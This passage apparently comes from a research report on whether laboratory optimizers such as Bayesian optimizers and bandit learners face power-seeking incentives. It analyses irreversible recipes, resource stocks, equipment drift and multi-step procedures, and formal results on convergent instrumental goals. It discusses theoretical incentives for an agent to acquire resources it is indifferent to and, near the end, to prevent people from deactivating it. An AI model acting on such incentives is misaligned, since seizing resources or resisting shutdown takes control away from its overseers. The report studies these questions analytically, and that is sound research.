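They argue that the theorem can fail even so. Imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in 60 directions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours "even" although the true position is odd. The evidence misleads in the same way at every other position. An observer who can bet 60 cents on either "odd" or "even" to win a dollar will always buy the losing bet after looking, and would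 do better not to look. The theorem fails here because the observer can't tell exactly what the evidence was. A laboratory optimizer doesn't have this problem, because it has the exact number that the instrument reported, even if that number is noisy. *Can free evidence be bad?* describes another exception, for agents with imprecise beliefs, but it doesn't apply to a Gaussian process, which assigns precise probabilities.

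The condition about side effects matters most for laboratories. It holds by definition in a pure bandit problem, but an experiment that wears out the detector violates it.

Experiments are not free in the theorem's sense, however, because each one uses up part of the budget. If all experiments cost the same, a campaign with ten left will have nine left whichever recipe the learner runs next. The learner may regret having spent an experiment on a useless recipe, but no recipe leaves it with a smaller budget than another. (This changes as soon as some recipes use more time or material than others.)

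### Knowledge without new options

I think we should call the search for information in a bandit problem power-seeking only in a weak sense. It resembles the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom described, since learners with very different objectives all have a reason to learn which recipes serve those objectives. But the information only helps the learner choose among the options it already had. Testing A doesn't add a new recipe or make B unavailable, and it takes nothing from anyone else. The second premise still holds for a learner if it means that every recipe remains available, but it is false if it means that nothing relevant changes from one experiment to the next.

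The power-seeking theorems also don't carry over simply to beliefs. They rely on permuting the rewards of states while keeping the transition probabilities fixed. For a recipe that succeeds or fails, a/(a + b) is both the expected reward and the probability of moving to the next belief, so we can't change one without changing the other. Many permuted goals would also be odd, such as wanting to believe that A has failed three times. The counts a and b can only grow, so the learner never returns to an earlier belief. The action log also never returned to an earlier state, and counting its reachable states wasn't useful. But the learner's beliefs, unlike the log, matter for what it should do next.

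An agent that learns can lose its data as well as its apparatus. Once it has tested all three recipes it can expect 3/4, but if somebody deletes the record before it settles on one, its expectation falls back to 1/2. It would also benefit from a longer campaign as long as there are recipes left to test. This gives it a reason to want its data kept and its budget extended, but no arm of a bandit problem affects either, so the reason can't influence which arm it plays.

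### Three recipes with unknown scores

Learning is different in a laboratory where one recipe is irreversible. In the three-recipe example, the scores are still independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but the agent now doesn't know them. A single run measures a recipe's score exactly. The agent wants the highest long-run average score, so any score lost on a few tests is negligible.

If every recipe resets, the agent runs each once and then repeats the best one. The order doesn't matter, and the expected long-run score is the average of the largest of three uniform numbers, 3/4. This equals the POWER we calculated for an agent that knows the scores, so having to learn them doesn't lower the expected long-run score.

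Now let C be absorbing, so that after running it once the agent collects C's score forever. If the agent runs C first, its expected score is 1/2. If it tests A first, it can keep A when the score is above 1/2 and otherwise move to C. Half the time it gets 3/4 on average and half the time it gets 1/2, so its expected score is 5/8.

Testing both A and B is better still. Let M be the higher of the two scores. The probability that M is below m is m², so its density is 2m. The agent keeps the better recipe if M is above 1/2 and otherwise moves to C, which is still worth 1/2 on average:

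$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{M, \tfrac{1}{2}\}\right] = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \int_{1/2}^{1} 2m^{2}\,dm = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{12} = \frac{17}{24}$$

| Plan | Expected long-run score |
|---|---|
| C is absorbing: run C first | 1/2 |
| C is absorbing: test A, then keep it or move to C | 5/8 |
| C is absorbing: test A and B, then keep the better one or move to C | 17/24 |
| Every recipe resets: test all three, then keep the best | 3/4 |

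The difference of 1/24 between the last two rows is the price of not being able to test C without committing to it.

Every learner of this kind therefore leaves C until last, whatever the scores turn out to be, and runs it only if A and B both score below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. When the agent knew the scores, it went straight to C in a third of the orderings. The long horizon isn't essential either, because at any discount rate above 0, A has the same expected score as C on the first run and leaves more choices for the second.

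The learner postpones C even if it has good reason to think C is the best recipe. If C's expected score is c instead of 1/2, the same calculation gives 2/3 + c³/3 for testing A and B first. With c = 0.9, that is about 0.91, slightly more than the 0.9 from running C at once.

This argument doesn't rely on counting permuted goals, so Thorstad's objection that permutations are motivationally inert doesn't apply to it. All these learners have the same goal, a high score, and they avoid C because they haven't yet learned whether being stuck with it would serve that goal. Their uncertainty would be harmless in a bandit problem, but it gives them a reason to keep their options open when one option is irreversible.

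An optimizer acts on this reason only if it looks ahead. Suppose the only goal is to find the highest score, A has scored 0.6, two experiments remain, and running C ruins the apparatus after giving its result. B and C each have an expected improvement of 0.08, so the one-step rule ranks them equally. But running C first ends the campaign with an expected improvement of 0.08, while running B and then C gives an expected total of about 0.139. A two-step rule whose model includes the damage would run B first.

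## How laboratory loops become sequential

In the three-recipe laboratory, one recipe could ruin the apparatus and the other two had no lasting effect. Actual laboratories are rarely so clear-cut. A reactor takes time to cool, a catalyst wears out, a reagent runs low, and a sample may be half finished when the software has to decide what to do with it. According to the second premise of the argument for exempting laboratory optimizers, none of this changes which states the laboratory can reach later. Whether that is true depends on how one experiment affects the next.

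### Moves between settings

In a droplet reactor, chemicals travel through a thin tube as a series of small droplets, each of which is an experiment. A large change in temperature disturbs the reactor, and its measurements are unreliable until it settles. Folch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SnAKe*, therefore give each experiment a cost that depends on the previous setting. In their simulated reactor, the gap between the actual and the intended value shrinks exponentially with a time constant α. If the setting changes by Δ and has to come within β of its new value, the wait is

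$$\alpha \ln\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose that α is 10 minutes, β is 5 degrees and the reactor starts at 20 °C. Running an experiment at 60 °C and then one at 100 °C requires 42 minutes of waiting, compared with 49 in the opposite order. Expected improvement does not account for the order, so using it may make the reactor switch back and forth between temperatures many times.

SnAKe instead draws a large set of promising settings from the Gaussian process and searches for the path through all of them with the smallest total penalty for changing settings, which is the travelling salesman problem. The reactor follows this path until new results arrive, then SnAKe draws a new set. A simple version of the method got stuck because every new set included some points near the best result so far, and the path always visited those first. The final version deletes candidates close to settings it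 has already tried. On a simulated chemical reaction with four variables, SnAKe's total penalty for changing settings was 45–55% of that of standard methods, and its final predictions were about as good.

Every setting is still available in this model, and the previous experiment affects only the price of reaching it. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Shafei and colleagues, 2024) rules out some moves. The state is the current setting, and a forbidden move has probability zero. In the main example, a flow reactor makes Knorr pyrazole, and the optimizer controls the ratio of the reactants and the time they spend in the reactor. Slowing the flow is easy, but speeding it up can spoil the readings. The time in the reactor may therefore only stay the same or increase during an episode of ten measurements, after which the reactor returns to its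 starting point. An optimizer that moves to a long reaction time too early can't try the shorter ones until the next episode. This is the kind of difference in reachability that the second premise excludes.

The planner keeps a set Z of settings that could still be the best, given the results so far. It looks for measurements that reduce its greatest remaining uncertainty about how any two of them compare:

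$$U = \max_{z,\,z' \in Z} \text{Var}\left[f(z) - f(z') \mid \text{past and planned measurements}\right]$$

This quantity depends on which settings the reactor visits, but not on their order. The planner can therefore work with visit frequencies, much like the visit distributions in the power-seeking theorems, instead of listing every path. It approximates U by giving each setting a reward, solves the resulting MDP, and repeats this several times to get a mixture of policies. It plans again after each step.

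Folch and colleagues could plan more than a hundred steps ahead this way, while methods that treat the whole record of results as the state are usually limited to fewer than three. The drawback is that the plan doesn't account for how later results will change it, although replanning partly makes up for this.

In computer benchmarks, the planner did better than the simpler methods on the pyrazole reactor. On a simulated lake, where a boat had to avoid obstacles and finish at a port, the planner correctly identified the worst contamination by the second trip in about half the runs. In a simulated free-electron laser, larger moves made the readings noisier, and accounting for this gave much better results than a model without state. The planner's advantage was smaller on standard test functions with a limit on step size, where two specialized methods, one of them a version of SnAKe, often did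 about as well.

### Wear, memory and drift

A laboratory's equipment and materials can also change while the list of possible recipes stays the same. Bandit theory distinguishes two causes of such change. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) write the average payoff of arm i as $\mu_i(t,n)$, where t is the round and n is the number of times the learner has already used the arm. The payoff of a restless arm depends only on t, as when a solution decomposes on the shelf. The payoff of a rested arm depends only on n, as when a catalyst loses activity with use.

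Restless arms still fit the definition of a bandit problem, but rested arms don't, because each use changes a later payoff. If payoffs never increase, though, an agent that knows the current payoffs doesn't need to plan ahead in either case. For example, if a catalyst declines only through use, its next use is worth the same today as tomorrow, so the agent collects the best payoffs by always taking the highest one available.

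Planning matters when some options decline with use and others decline with time. Suppose a laboratory has four experiments left. Recipe A uses a catalyst that scores 1 on its first two uses and 0 after that. Recipe B uses a solution that scores 0.5 in the first two rounds and 0 after that. If the laboratory always picks the higher-scoring recipe, it runs A twice, but by then the solution has spoiled, so the total is 2. Running B twice and then A twice gives 3.

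A learner also doesn't know whether the catalyst will wear out, and if it lasts, running B first is a mistake. Seznec and colleagues prove that for any learning method there is a T-round problem of this kind in which it loses at least about T/8 compared with the best plan. When only one kind of decline is present, their algorithm comes close to the best possible regret, even if the kind isn't specified in advance.

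Even with restless arms, the learner has past observations to keep track of if it sees an arm's condition only when it uses that arm. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues, 2012) turns such a problem into an MDP whose state lists each arm's last observed condition and how long ago it was observed. For example, one instrument might have long good and bad spells, while another works half the time at random. After a failure, the first instrument has less than an even chance of working at any later time, but the best policy still checks it occasionally in case a good spell has begun. The check changes what the learner knows without affecting the instrument, so the MDP's state is another information state.

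Researchers have measured carry-over in particle accelerators. The field of an accelerator magnet depends on earlier currents as well as the present one, an effect called hysteresis, so the same setting can produce different beams. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) explains that a Gaussian process given only the present current treats these differences as random noise. This makes its predictions less accurate, and its uncertainty estimates too small in some regions and too large in others. The optimizer converged faster when a hysteresis model calculated the field from the history of currents and the Gaussian process predicted the beam from that field. *Differentiable Preisach Modeling for Characterization and Optimization of Accelerator Systems with Hysteresis* (2022) reports that, in tests on physical magnets, beam measurements alone were enough to work out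 how a magnet's history affected its field.

Chemical equipment usually changes more slowly. *Risk Minimization in Scale-Up of Biomass and Waste Carbon Upgrading Processes* lists carbon deposits, poisoning and the clumping of nanoparticles among the reasons yields fall over time. *Iron-streptomycin derived catalyst for efficient oxygen reduction reaction* cites earlier work in which biological fouling had reduced the performance of microbial fuel cells, which get electricity from bacteria, by 90.7% after three months.

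Cleaning can undo some of this, and a laboratory can measure how much. In *A New Strategy of Chemical Photo Grafting Metal Organic Framework*, researchers rinsed a filter membrane after each cycle and put it under a lamp for an hour so that it would not affect the next experiment. They measured recovery by dividing the flow of pure water at the start of the second cycle by the flow at the start of the first. Small losses can compound. If every cleaning restored 95% of the previous flow, only 36% of the original flow would remain after 20 cycles.

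Cleaning between experiments makes them independent, but it can hide how a material ages in use. *Dynamic Coordination Microenvironments of Fe Single-Atom Catalysts in Advanced Oxidation Processes* calls repeated batches a weak test of durability because washing removes what has accumulated, whereas in continuous flow, fouling and the build-up of products keep affecting each other.

An instrument's drift often doesn't depend on the recipes. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) simulates an accelerator whose conditions drift either steadily or in cycles of 40 to 100 iterations, and gives the optimizer only noisy measurements. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) handles drift by fitting the model only to a sliding window of recent results. A shorter window lets the model adapt faster but leaves it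 with less data.

Updating on new measurements also helps when the instrument has a constant error. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) tested this offline with readings 20% too high or too low. The best method that kept updating needed about 3.2 measurements to reach its target, while a model that began with perfect knowledge but never updated needed 7.3 or 5.8, depending on the direction of the error.

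### Shared supplies

Experiments can also affect each other by drawing on the same stock of materials. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) gives the standard model. In each round the learner chooses an arm, receives a reward and uses up some amount of each of several resources. Each resource has a fixed budget, and the process stops when one runs out. Time is one of the resources, and every arm uses the same amount of it. To plan well, the learner has to know how much of each resource is left.

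Suppose a laboratory has time for ten experiments and 20 units of an expensive reagent, and wants the highest total score. Recipe A scores 0.9 and uses 3 units, while B scores 0.4 and uses 1 unit. Running A six times and B twice gives 6.2, but running each recipe five times uses all the time and reagent and gives 6.5. The best plan therefore combines the recipes, even though A always scores higher. Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget-Limited Multi-Armed Bandits*, point to this need to combine options as the main difference from an ordinary bandit problem, in which a learner that knows the payoffs just repeats the best arm.

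A campaign meant only to find the best recipe has a similar problem, because a test that uses a lot of supplies now may leave too little for several smaller tests later. Its state therefore includes the remaining supplies, even though the total score doesn't matter.

The dependence disappears if the supplies are large enough. As Slivkins notes, the problem becomes an ordinary bandit when every budget equals the number of rounds and no arm uses more than one unit of anything per round. The dye-mixing robot, for example, made 48 mixtures of 250 microlitres each, so a campaign could use at most 12 millilitres of any one colour. With at least that much in every reservoir, plus enough to cover liquid lost in the tubes, the robot could not have run out of dye, whatever mixtures it chose. Each mixture also used exactly one well, so the number of wells left depended only on how many mixtures the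 robot had made.

Equipment can be a limited resource. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* recommends that laboratories report how long they can operate with and without human help, and distinguish demonstrated times from theoretical ones. If some recipes shorten the operating time more than others, the state should also include the remaining operating time.

### Procedures with several steps

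So far, this report has treated a recipe as a single action, but many materials take a long series of steps to make. *AlphaFlow* (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated laboratory that uses reinforcement learning to grow shells of cadmium sulfide on tiny particles of cadmium selenide. The particles float in a 10-microlitre droplet, and at each step the software chooses which of four liquids to inject. With up to 20 injections, there are more than 10<sup>12</sup> possible sequences.

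The software's state is the last four injections. One model predicts the reward of each possible next step, and another predicts whether that step will make the droplet unusable. The software simulates sequences four steps ahead and chooses a first step whose prospects are good or still uncertain.

A bad early step was a considerable risk. The laboratory tried all 64 possible sequences of three injections, and 45% ended in a failed droplet. In some failures, the particles became unstable and moved into the wrong liquid, where the instruments could no longer measure them. Failure is an absorbing state only for the droplet, since the laboratory sends it to waste and starts again with another.

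After 920 injections, the software settled on a repeating cycle of five injections, compared with seven in the conventional procedure. Over six cycles, the new procedure moved the particles' absorption peak 26 nanometres further, a sign of thicker shells, and made their light emission 450% stronger. Some of the advantage depended on the age of the starting solution. When the particles had been diluted less than two days earlier, shell growth didn't stall under either procedure, although the new one still gave brighter particles. The solution's age was therefore a relevant part of the state that the list of four injections left out.

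A second campaign, in which the software adjusted volumes and times, gives the clearest evidence that the steps depend on each other. The amount of oleylamine (a stabilizing liquid) in the first injection made no visible difference to the immediate predicted reward, but it determined whether the droplet would fail two or three injections later. A myopic optimizer would have had no basis for choosing one amount over another.

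We can still describe this laboratory as a bandit problem if we treat each complete sequence as one arm and each droplet as one round. This description is accurate if the software fixes the whole sequence in advance and every droplet starts in the same condition. If the software instead checks the droplet after each step and uses the result to choose the next step, the same robot's task is an MDP.

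Torresi and Friederich show what a laboratory gains by deciding along the way. They describe a process in which the output of each stage, $h_i$, depends on the settings for that stage and on the previous output:

$$h_i = f_i(x_i,\, h_{i-1}) + \text{noise}$$

The method fits a Gaussian process to each stage and passes the uncertainty of each prediction on to the next stage. It also keeps an inventory of half-finished samples. At each step, the software can continue with one of these or start a new one, choosing whichever has the higher expected improvement in the final result.

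A solar cell, for example, consists of several layers, and its efficiency can't be measured until the cell is complete. Suppose that the first layer costs 1 to make, the remaining layers cost 10 in total, and one first layer in three is good enough to produce a good cell. A laboratory that always finishes its samples pays 33 on average for each good cell. If it can recognize a good first layer, it makes three on average and finishes only one, for a total of 13.

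On artificial two-stage problems, Torresi and Friederich's method did better than standard Bayesian optimization in all nine combinations of easier and harder stages they tested. It kept an advantage in a three-stage test where the software had access to only half of each intermediate output, while standard Bayesian optimization did no better than random search. These results show that the inventory is a useful state, because a laboratory with a promising half-finished sample has an option that another laboratory would have to spend time and materials to get. The tests used artificial functions and existing data on molecules, so they don't show how well the method works with samples that spoil in storage.

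Modelling each operation separately also helps when the procedure itself changes. *Object-Flow Machine Learning* (Ozaki, Kaizu and Takahashi, 2026) represents a procedure as a graph of operations such as mixing, culture and colony counting. Procedures that share an operation use the same model of it, so the software can predict the outcome of a new procedure from results with old ones. In the paper's example, two ways of building DNA and putting it into cells differ only in the step that joins the pieces. The software learns only from the final measurement, here the number of colonies.

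A laboratory procedure can be modelled as a sequence of separate steps only if the state passed from one step to the next contains everything relevant to the later steps. The result of electroporation, which uses an electric field to get DNA into cells, must depend only on the sample received and the strength of the field. If the device also carries residue from the previous sample, the model needs that residue as an input. Final measurements don't always identify the hidden states between steps, because different models of the steps can give the same predictions for the whole procedure.

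### Samples with a history

Living samples change even when nobody is experimenting on them. *Cold adaptation and replicable microbial community development during long-term low-temperature anaerobic digestion* describes two reactors in which microbes treated artificial sewage. One worked well from the beginning, but the other took about 56 days to start up. Their performance differed significantly in the first phase, and both performed well once the second began. If someone had tried a different recipe in each reactor during the first phase, the difference in start-up could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the recipes.

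A culture's state may include its age, density and past exposures, so experiments on one culture can form a sequence even if the equipment is perfectly clean. Laboratories usually avoid this by freezing many portions of the same stock and thawing a new one for each experiment, although thawed portions may also differ.

Some measurements destroy the sample. Conventional methods for reading the gene activity of single cells break the cells open, as Ozaki and colleagues note, so researchers can't measure the same cell again. The measurement therefore can't affect a later one on that cell, but the software also gets no data on how an individual cell changes. It has to infer a treatment's effect by comparing different cells, which may have had different histories.

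### Finding dependence in the data

A laboratory can look for these effects in its own results. We can write each score as

$$y_t = f(x_t) + g(x_{t-1}) + h(t) + \text{noise}$$

where $x_t$ is the present recipe and $x_{t-1}$ is the previous one. If g is constant and h changes, the laboratory drifts but the previous recipe makes no difference. If g varies, there is carry-over. Slow wear may require a longer history, such as the number of times each recipe has run.

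These terms are hard to separate using the record of an ordinary optimization campaign, because the optimizer runs promising recipes more often towards the end. If a lamp slowly dims and lowers all the scores, the later recipes look worse than they are. Running recipes in random order breaks the link between recipe and time. Only the first 12 mixtures in each of the Bayesian dye campaigns were random, so the other 36 would be much less useful for this purpose.

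Repeating a control recipe at regular intervals shows drift more directly, since only the laboratory can have changed between runs. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that repeating a condition can also help to estimate the noise and check whether a result is reproducible. To detect carry-over, the laboratory also has to vary what comes before the control. It might run recipe A eight times after another run of A and eight times after a suspect recipe B, in random order. With a measurement noise of 0.05, the difference between A's two average results has a standard error of 0.025. The test would detect a true difference of 0.07 about 80% of the time, but it would take up about half of a 48-experiment campaign.

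Rare damage is harder to find. Even if 48 experiments pass without a breakdown, the risk could be as high as 6% per experiment, at 95% confidence. The record also contains no direct evidence about untried recipes.

When the laboratory can observe the relevant state, it can test directly whether its actions change that state. This is the arrow from action to next state that Gazi and colleagues use to distinguish an MDP from a contextual bandit. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, compare two hypotheses. Under the bandit hypothesis,

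$$P(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s)$$

for every action a. Under the alternative, at least one action changes the probability of some next state.

Suppose a detector is clean before each of 20 runs and afterwards passes a reference measurement in nine out of ten runs of recipe A but only four out of ten runs of recipe B. With a uniform prior for each unknown chance of passing, these results are about 6.4 times as likely if the recipe affects that chance as if it doesn't. The data are so few that the conclusion can depend on prior knowledge of the equipment. Someone who began with even odds would now give the bandit hypothesis, that the recipe makes no difference, a probability of 13.5%, while someone who began 90% sure of it would still give it 58%.

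Zhang and colleagues build the test into a learning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the algorithm uses a bandit method with a probability equal to its current confidence in the bandit hypothesis, and an MDP method otherwise. In simulations, it outperformed bandit methods in MDPs and MDP methods in bandits. The test covers only recorded states, so it could classify a detector as unaffected because nobody measured the residue.

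Another approach is to use an MDP method from the beginning and accept some waste if the problem turns out to be a bandit. Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, show that this waste can be small in the long run. In a general MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the main term in their algorithm's regret after T steps is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithms. If the problem is really a contextual bandit, this term falls to $\sqrt{SAT}$ without the algorithm being given the problem type in advance.

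A mistake in a bandit problem reduces only the present reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest achievable total of future rewards can differ by at most 1 between contexts, whereas in a Markov decision process (MDP) it can differ between states by as much as H, the number of steps in an episode. The algorithm gives a bonus to actions it has little data on, and the bonus depends on how widely its estimates of future value vary between states. In a bandit problem these estimates soon become similar across states, so the algorithm stops exploring differences that don't exist.

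This result is of little use to a small laboratory because of the terms that don't grow with T. The largest of them is of the order of

$$\frac{S^{2} A H^{2.5}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min}}}$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest context. With three equally likely contexts, ten actions and episodes of 40 steps, this comes to about 1.6 million, leaving out constants. The main term would overtake it only after about 80 billion steps. The guarantee might reassure a website with a huge number of users, but not a laboratory with 48 experiments.

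With so little data, planning only a short way ahead can work better even when the problem is an MDP. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to short-horizon planning having fewer policies to choose from, which reduces the risk of fitting a plan to noise. The success of a stateless optimizer is therefore not good evidence that its laboratory has no states.

The second premise is not true of laboratories in general, regardless of what incentives the states create. It is close to true for the dye-mixing robot, which used a fresh well and tip for every mixture. For other laboratories, the table shows what a model would have to include and how the laboratory could remove the dependence instead.

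| Source of dependence | State the model needs | What restores independence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or restricted changes of setting | Current settings | A return to the same starting point before each run, at the same cost |
| Hysteresis | Past settings, or the magnetic field they left behind | A fixed cycle of settings before each run |
| Fouling and wear | Earlier runs, or a recent reference measurement | Complete cleaning or a new part |
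| Drift unrelated to the recipes | Time, or a recent reference measurement | Already independent of the choices; recalibration makes results comparable |
| Shared supplies | Amounts left | Refills, or more than any plan could use |
| Several steps per sample | Steps so far, intermediate measurements and half-finished samples | Fixing the whole procedure in advance and starting with a fresh sample |
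| Living or ageing samples | Age, condition and past treatment | A new portion of the same stock for each run |

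## Which kinds of sequence reward keeping options open

A laboratory can have states without giving its optimizer any reason to seek power. Suppose a robot arm serves two benches with four recipes each, and needs one time slot to move between them. The arm's position is a state because it affects what the robot can do next, and a good planner will plan ahead by grouping the recipes by bench to save time. But the two benches offer structurally identical options, so within every orbit, the first bench has more POWER than the second as often as the second has more than the first. The planner's preference for a bench therefore depends entirely on the recipes' rewards.

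Keeping options open is useful only if some actions leave more choices for later than others. That depends on whether the laboratory can reset its state, has a stock it can only use up, can lose something for good, or can gain something it didn't have.

### Four structures in one campaign

In one example, a campaign has 40 time slots left, an experiment normally fills one slot, and the aim is to find the highest score. There are plenty of untested recipes, and their scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the best of n results averages n/(n + 1).

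Suppose one recipe is corrosive, and somebody has to clean the apparatus for three slots before the next experiment. Running this recipe first leaves time for 37 results, with an expected best score of 0.974. Running it last, when no later experiment needs clean apparatus, allows 40 results and raises the expected best score to 0.976. Most objectives therefore favour postponing it, but only slightly, in line with the earlier bound on the loss from a reset. With five slots left, cleaning would take up most of the remaining time, and the expected best score is 0.67 if the recipe runs first and 0.83 if it runs last.

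Now suppose that nothing needs cleaning, but every experiment uses a reagent, and only 20 units are left. Most recipes use one unit and some use two. Choosing a two-unit recipe next means one fewer result by the end, which lowers the expected best score from 0.952 to 0.950. Using only two-unit recipes would lower it to 0.909. A planner therefore has a reason to save reagent, but not by the end of the campaign, when leftover units are worthless.

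A laboratory with six units of a reagent can carry out every plan that is possible with five, plus some others. Tarsney's results therefore imply that an agent with random goals will choose the larger stock more than half the time. But an agent whose favourite recipes don't use the reagent won't give up anything to save it.

Irreversible losses can matter far more than time lost to cleaning. If the corrosive recipe ruins the only detector, running it first yields a single result and an expected score of 0.5, compared with 0.976 for running it last. Even a 1% chance of ruin lowers the expected score by about 0.005, more than twice the reduction from three slots of certain cleaning.

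Sometimes every available action is irreversible, which Turner and colleagues compare to a fork in the road. For example, a laboratory might have one piece of a rare crystal. Polishing it leaves five possible final products, and grinding it leaves two others, both powders. Their theorem about long-run patterns favours polishing, although an agent that knows it wants one of the powders will still grind the crystal at once.

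In these cases, the optimizer can at best lose fewer options. It can gain options if, for example, it can use one slot to order 20 more units of reagent. This gives it 39 results instead of 20 and raises the expected best score from 0.952 to 0.975. A second order would reduce the score slightly, to 0.974, because the laboratory is now short of time rather than reagent.

Maintenance and access to other instruments work the same way. For the table, we assume that each takes one slot, that the worn detector has ten runs left, and that scores on the current instrument are uniform only up to 0.8.

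| Structure | Favoured action | Expected best score with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset that takes three slots | Run the corrosive recipe last | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Stock that only runs down | Choose a one-unit recipe next | 0.952 | 0.950 |
| Permanent loss of the detector | Run the corrosive recipe last | 0.976 | 0.500 |
| Added supplies | Order reagent once | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Added running time | Service the worn detector | 0.975 | 0.909 |
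| Added recipes | Get access to a better instrument | 0.975 | 0.780 |

The favoured actions are the same whether the optimizer's target is a green dye or a stable catalyst, provided that the recipe isn't known in advance.

### Regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formally model actions that add options. They divide the universe into regions. In a laboratory, these might be the sample plate, the reagent store and another group's instrument. At each step, the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for every region $i$, and the region's next state depends only on $a_i$ and the region's current state $s_i$.

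The agent also holds a set of resources, $R^t$, which can include machines, techniques and access as well as materials. At step t it allocates some of them, $R_i^t$, to region i, and no resource can go to two regions at once. The allocation determines which actions are available there, although doing nothing is always possible. Each region then gives back a set of resources, so the agent's holdings at the next step are

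$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \;\cup\; \bigcup_i T_i^R\big(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t\big)$$

The first part is the resources the agent kept in reserve, and the function $T_i^R$ gives the resources that come back from region i. The process ends after finitely many steps. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total utility, $U = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the final state of region i. One region can therefore affect another only through the agent's resources.

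An action is "null" if it gives back nothing that the agent didn't put in. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that always gives back at least what the agent put in and at least once gives back something new.

The main result, Theorem 2, concerns a region i to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get elsewhere without additional resources. Suppose that a plan b for the other regions has utility U(b) > u, and that a cheap lunch in region i would supply what b needs in time, without using anything b needs elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes new resources from region i, because a plan that takes none gets at most u elsewhere, combining the cheap lunch with b gets more, and the agent doesn't care what happens to region i itself.

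Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most $\Delta u_i$, the conclusion still holds as long as

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

Suppose a laboratory agent can reach a score of 0.70 with its own supplies and 0.85 with reagents from a shared store, which it can take without penalty. If the objective doesn't depend on the state of the store, every optimal plan takes some reagents. If the state of the store can change the objective by up to 0.10, every optimal plan still takes some, because 0.85 is more than 0.70 + 0.10. If it can change the objective by 0.20, the theorem no longer determines whether every optimal plan takes reagents.

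Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits, divided into regions of m bits each. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others contain at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. The agent can use only one unit of energy per zero, so if the other regions had only two zeros, it would have no reason to burn more than two bits.

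The model assumes a perfect planner that is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they can represent the agent's death only crudely, as a state after which its actions have no effect. Tarsney objects that the results assume separate regions and particular rules for resources, so they give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Those assumptions describe a laboratory's stockroom fairly well, though they are narrow for a model of a universe.

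### Thrift and acquisition

In a laboratory with a fixed inventory, experiments use up some supplies, such as reagents, and return others, such as a robot's gripper. No action yields new resources, so every action is null and there are no cheap lunches, which means Theorem 2 never applies. The agent can only divide its existing supplies among the experiments, so it has an incentive to use them sparingly.

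Adding a supplier changes this, because placing an order brings in something the agent didn't have. If the department pays and the objective ignores the department's account, the order is a cheap lunch. Theorem 2 then implies that every optimal plan acquires something from the supplier, provided the new supplies make a better result possible. If the campaign pays from its own budget, it loses money as it gains reagent, so the order isn't a cheap lunch. Ordering may still be worthwhile, but the agent now has to be thrifty with money instead.

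The price also affects how much the agent acquires. Suppose it can order only once and will need between 0 and 40 units, all amounts equally likely. Each unit it needs is worth 1 to the objective, and leftover units are worth nothing. At a price of 0.25 per unit, the best order is 30 units, because the chance of needing more than that is 0.25. If the units are free, the agent should order at least 40, which is twice what it expects to need.

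The objective then doesn't penalize ordering 400. Theorem 1 of the resource model is similar. If an optimal plan leaves room for a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, there is also an optimal plan that takes resources from that region, even if they are useless. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will take them, but the agent's indifference doesn't guarantee that it won't.

Thorstad replies that none of this is surprising, since most decision-makers sometimes move resources from one place to another, and often they should. For example, he grinds coffee beans every morning and cares little for their welfare. He also points out that in the bit universe the weight of each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give a high weight to the region where people live. The agent would then move resources into that region.

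This reply is partly right for a laboratory. Penalizing the optimizer for the resources it takes is easy once somebody has thought of it, and a penalty of 0.25 was enough to reduce the order by at least a quarter. But a designer who writes an objective for a dye has no particular reason to mention the department's account or the neighbours' reagents, and if the objective omits them, the optimizer can take them without penalty.

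### When stopping is a state

Turner and colleagues expect agents that maximize average reward to prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". Whether it is possible depends on how the campaign ends. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to check. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which includes the agent's decision D, its utility U and any other relevant variables. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

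$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}^D\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \text{pa}^D\right]$$

Here $\text{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if X took the value that another decision d would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. So the agent has the incentive if its influence on X by itself affects its utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility.

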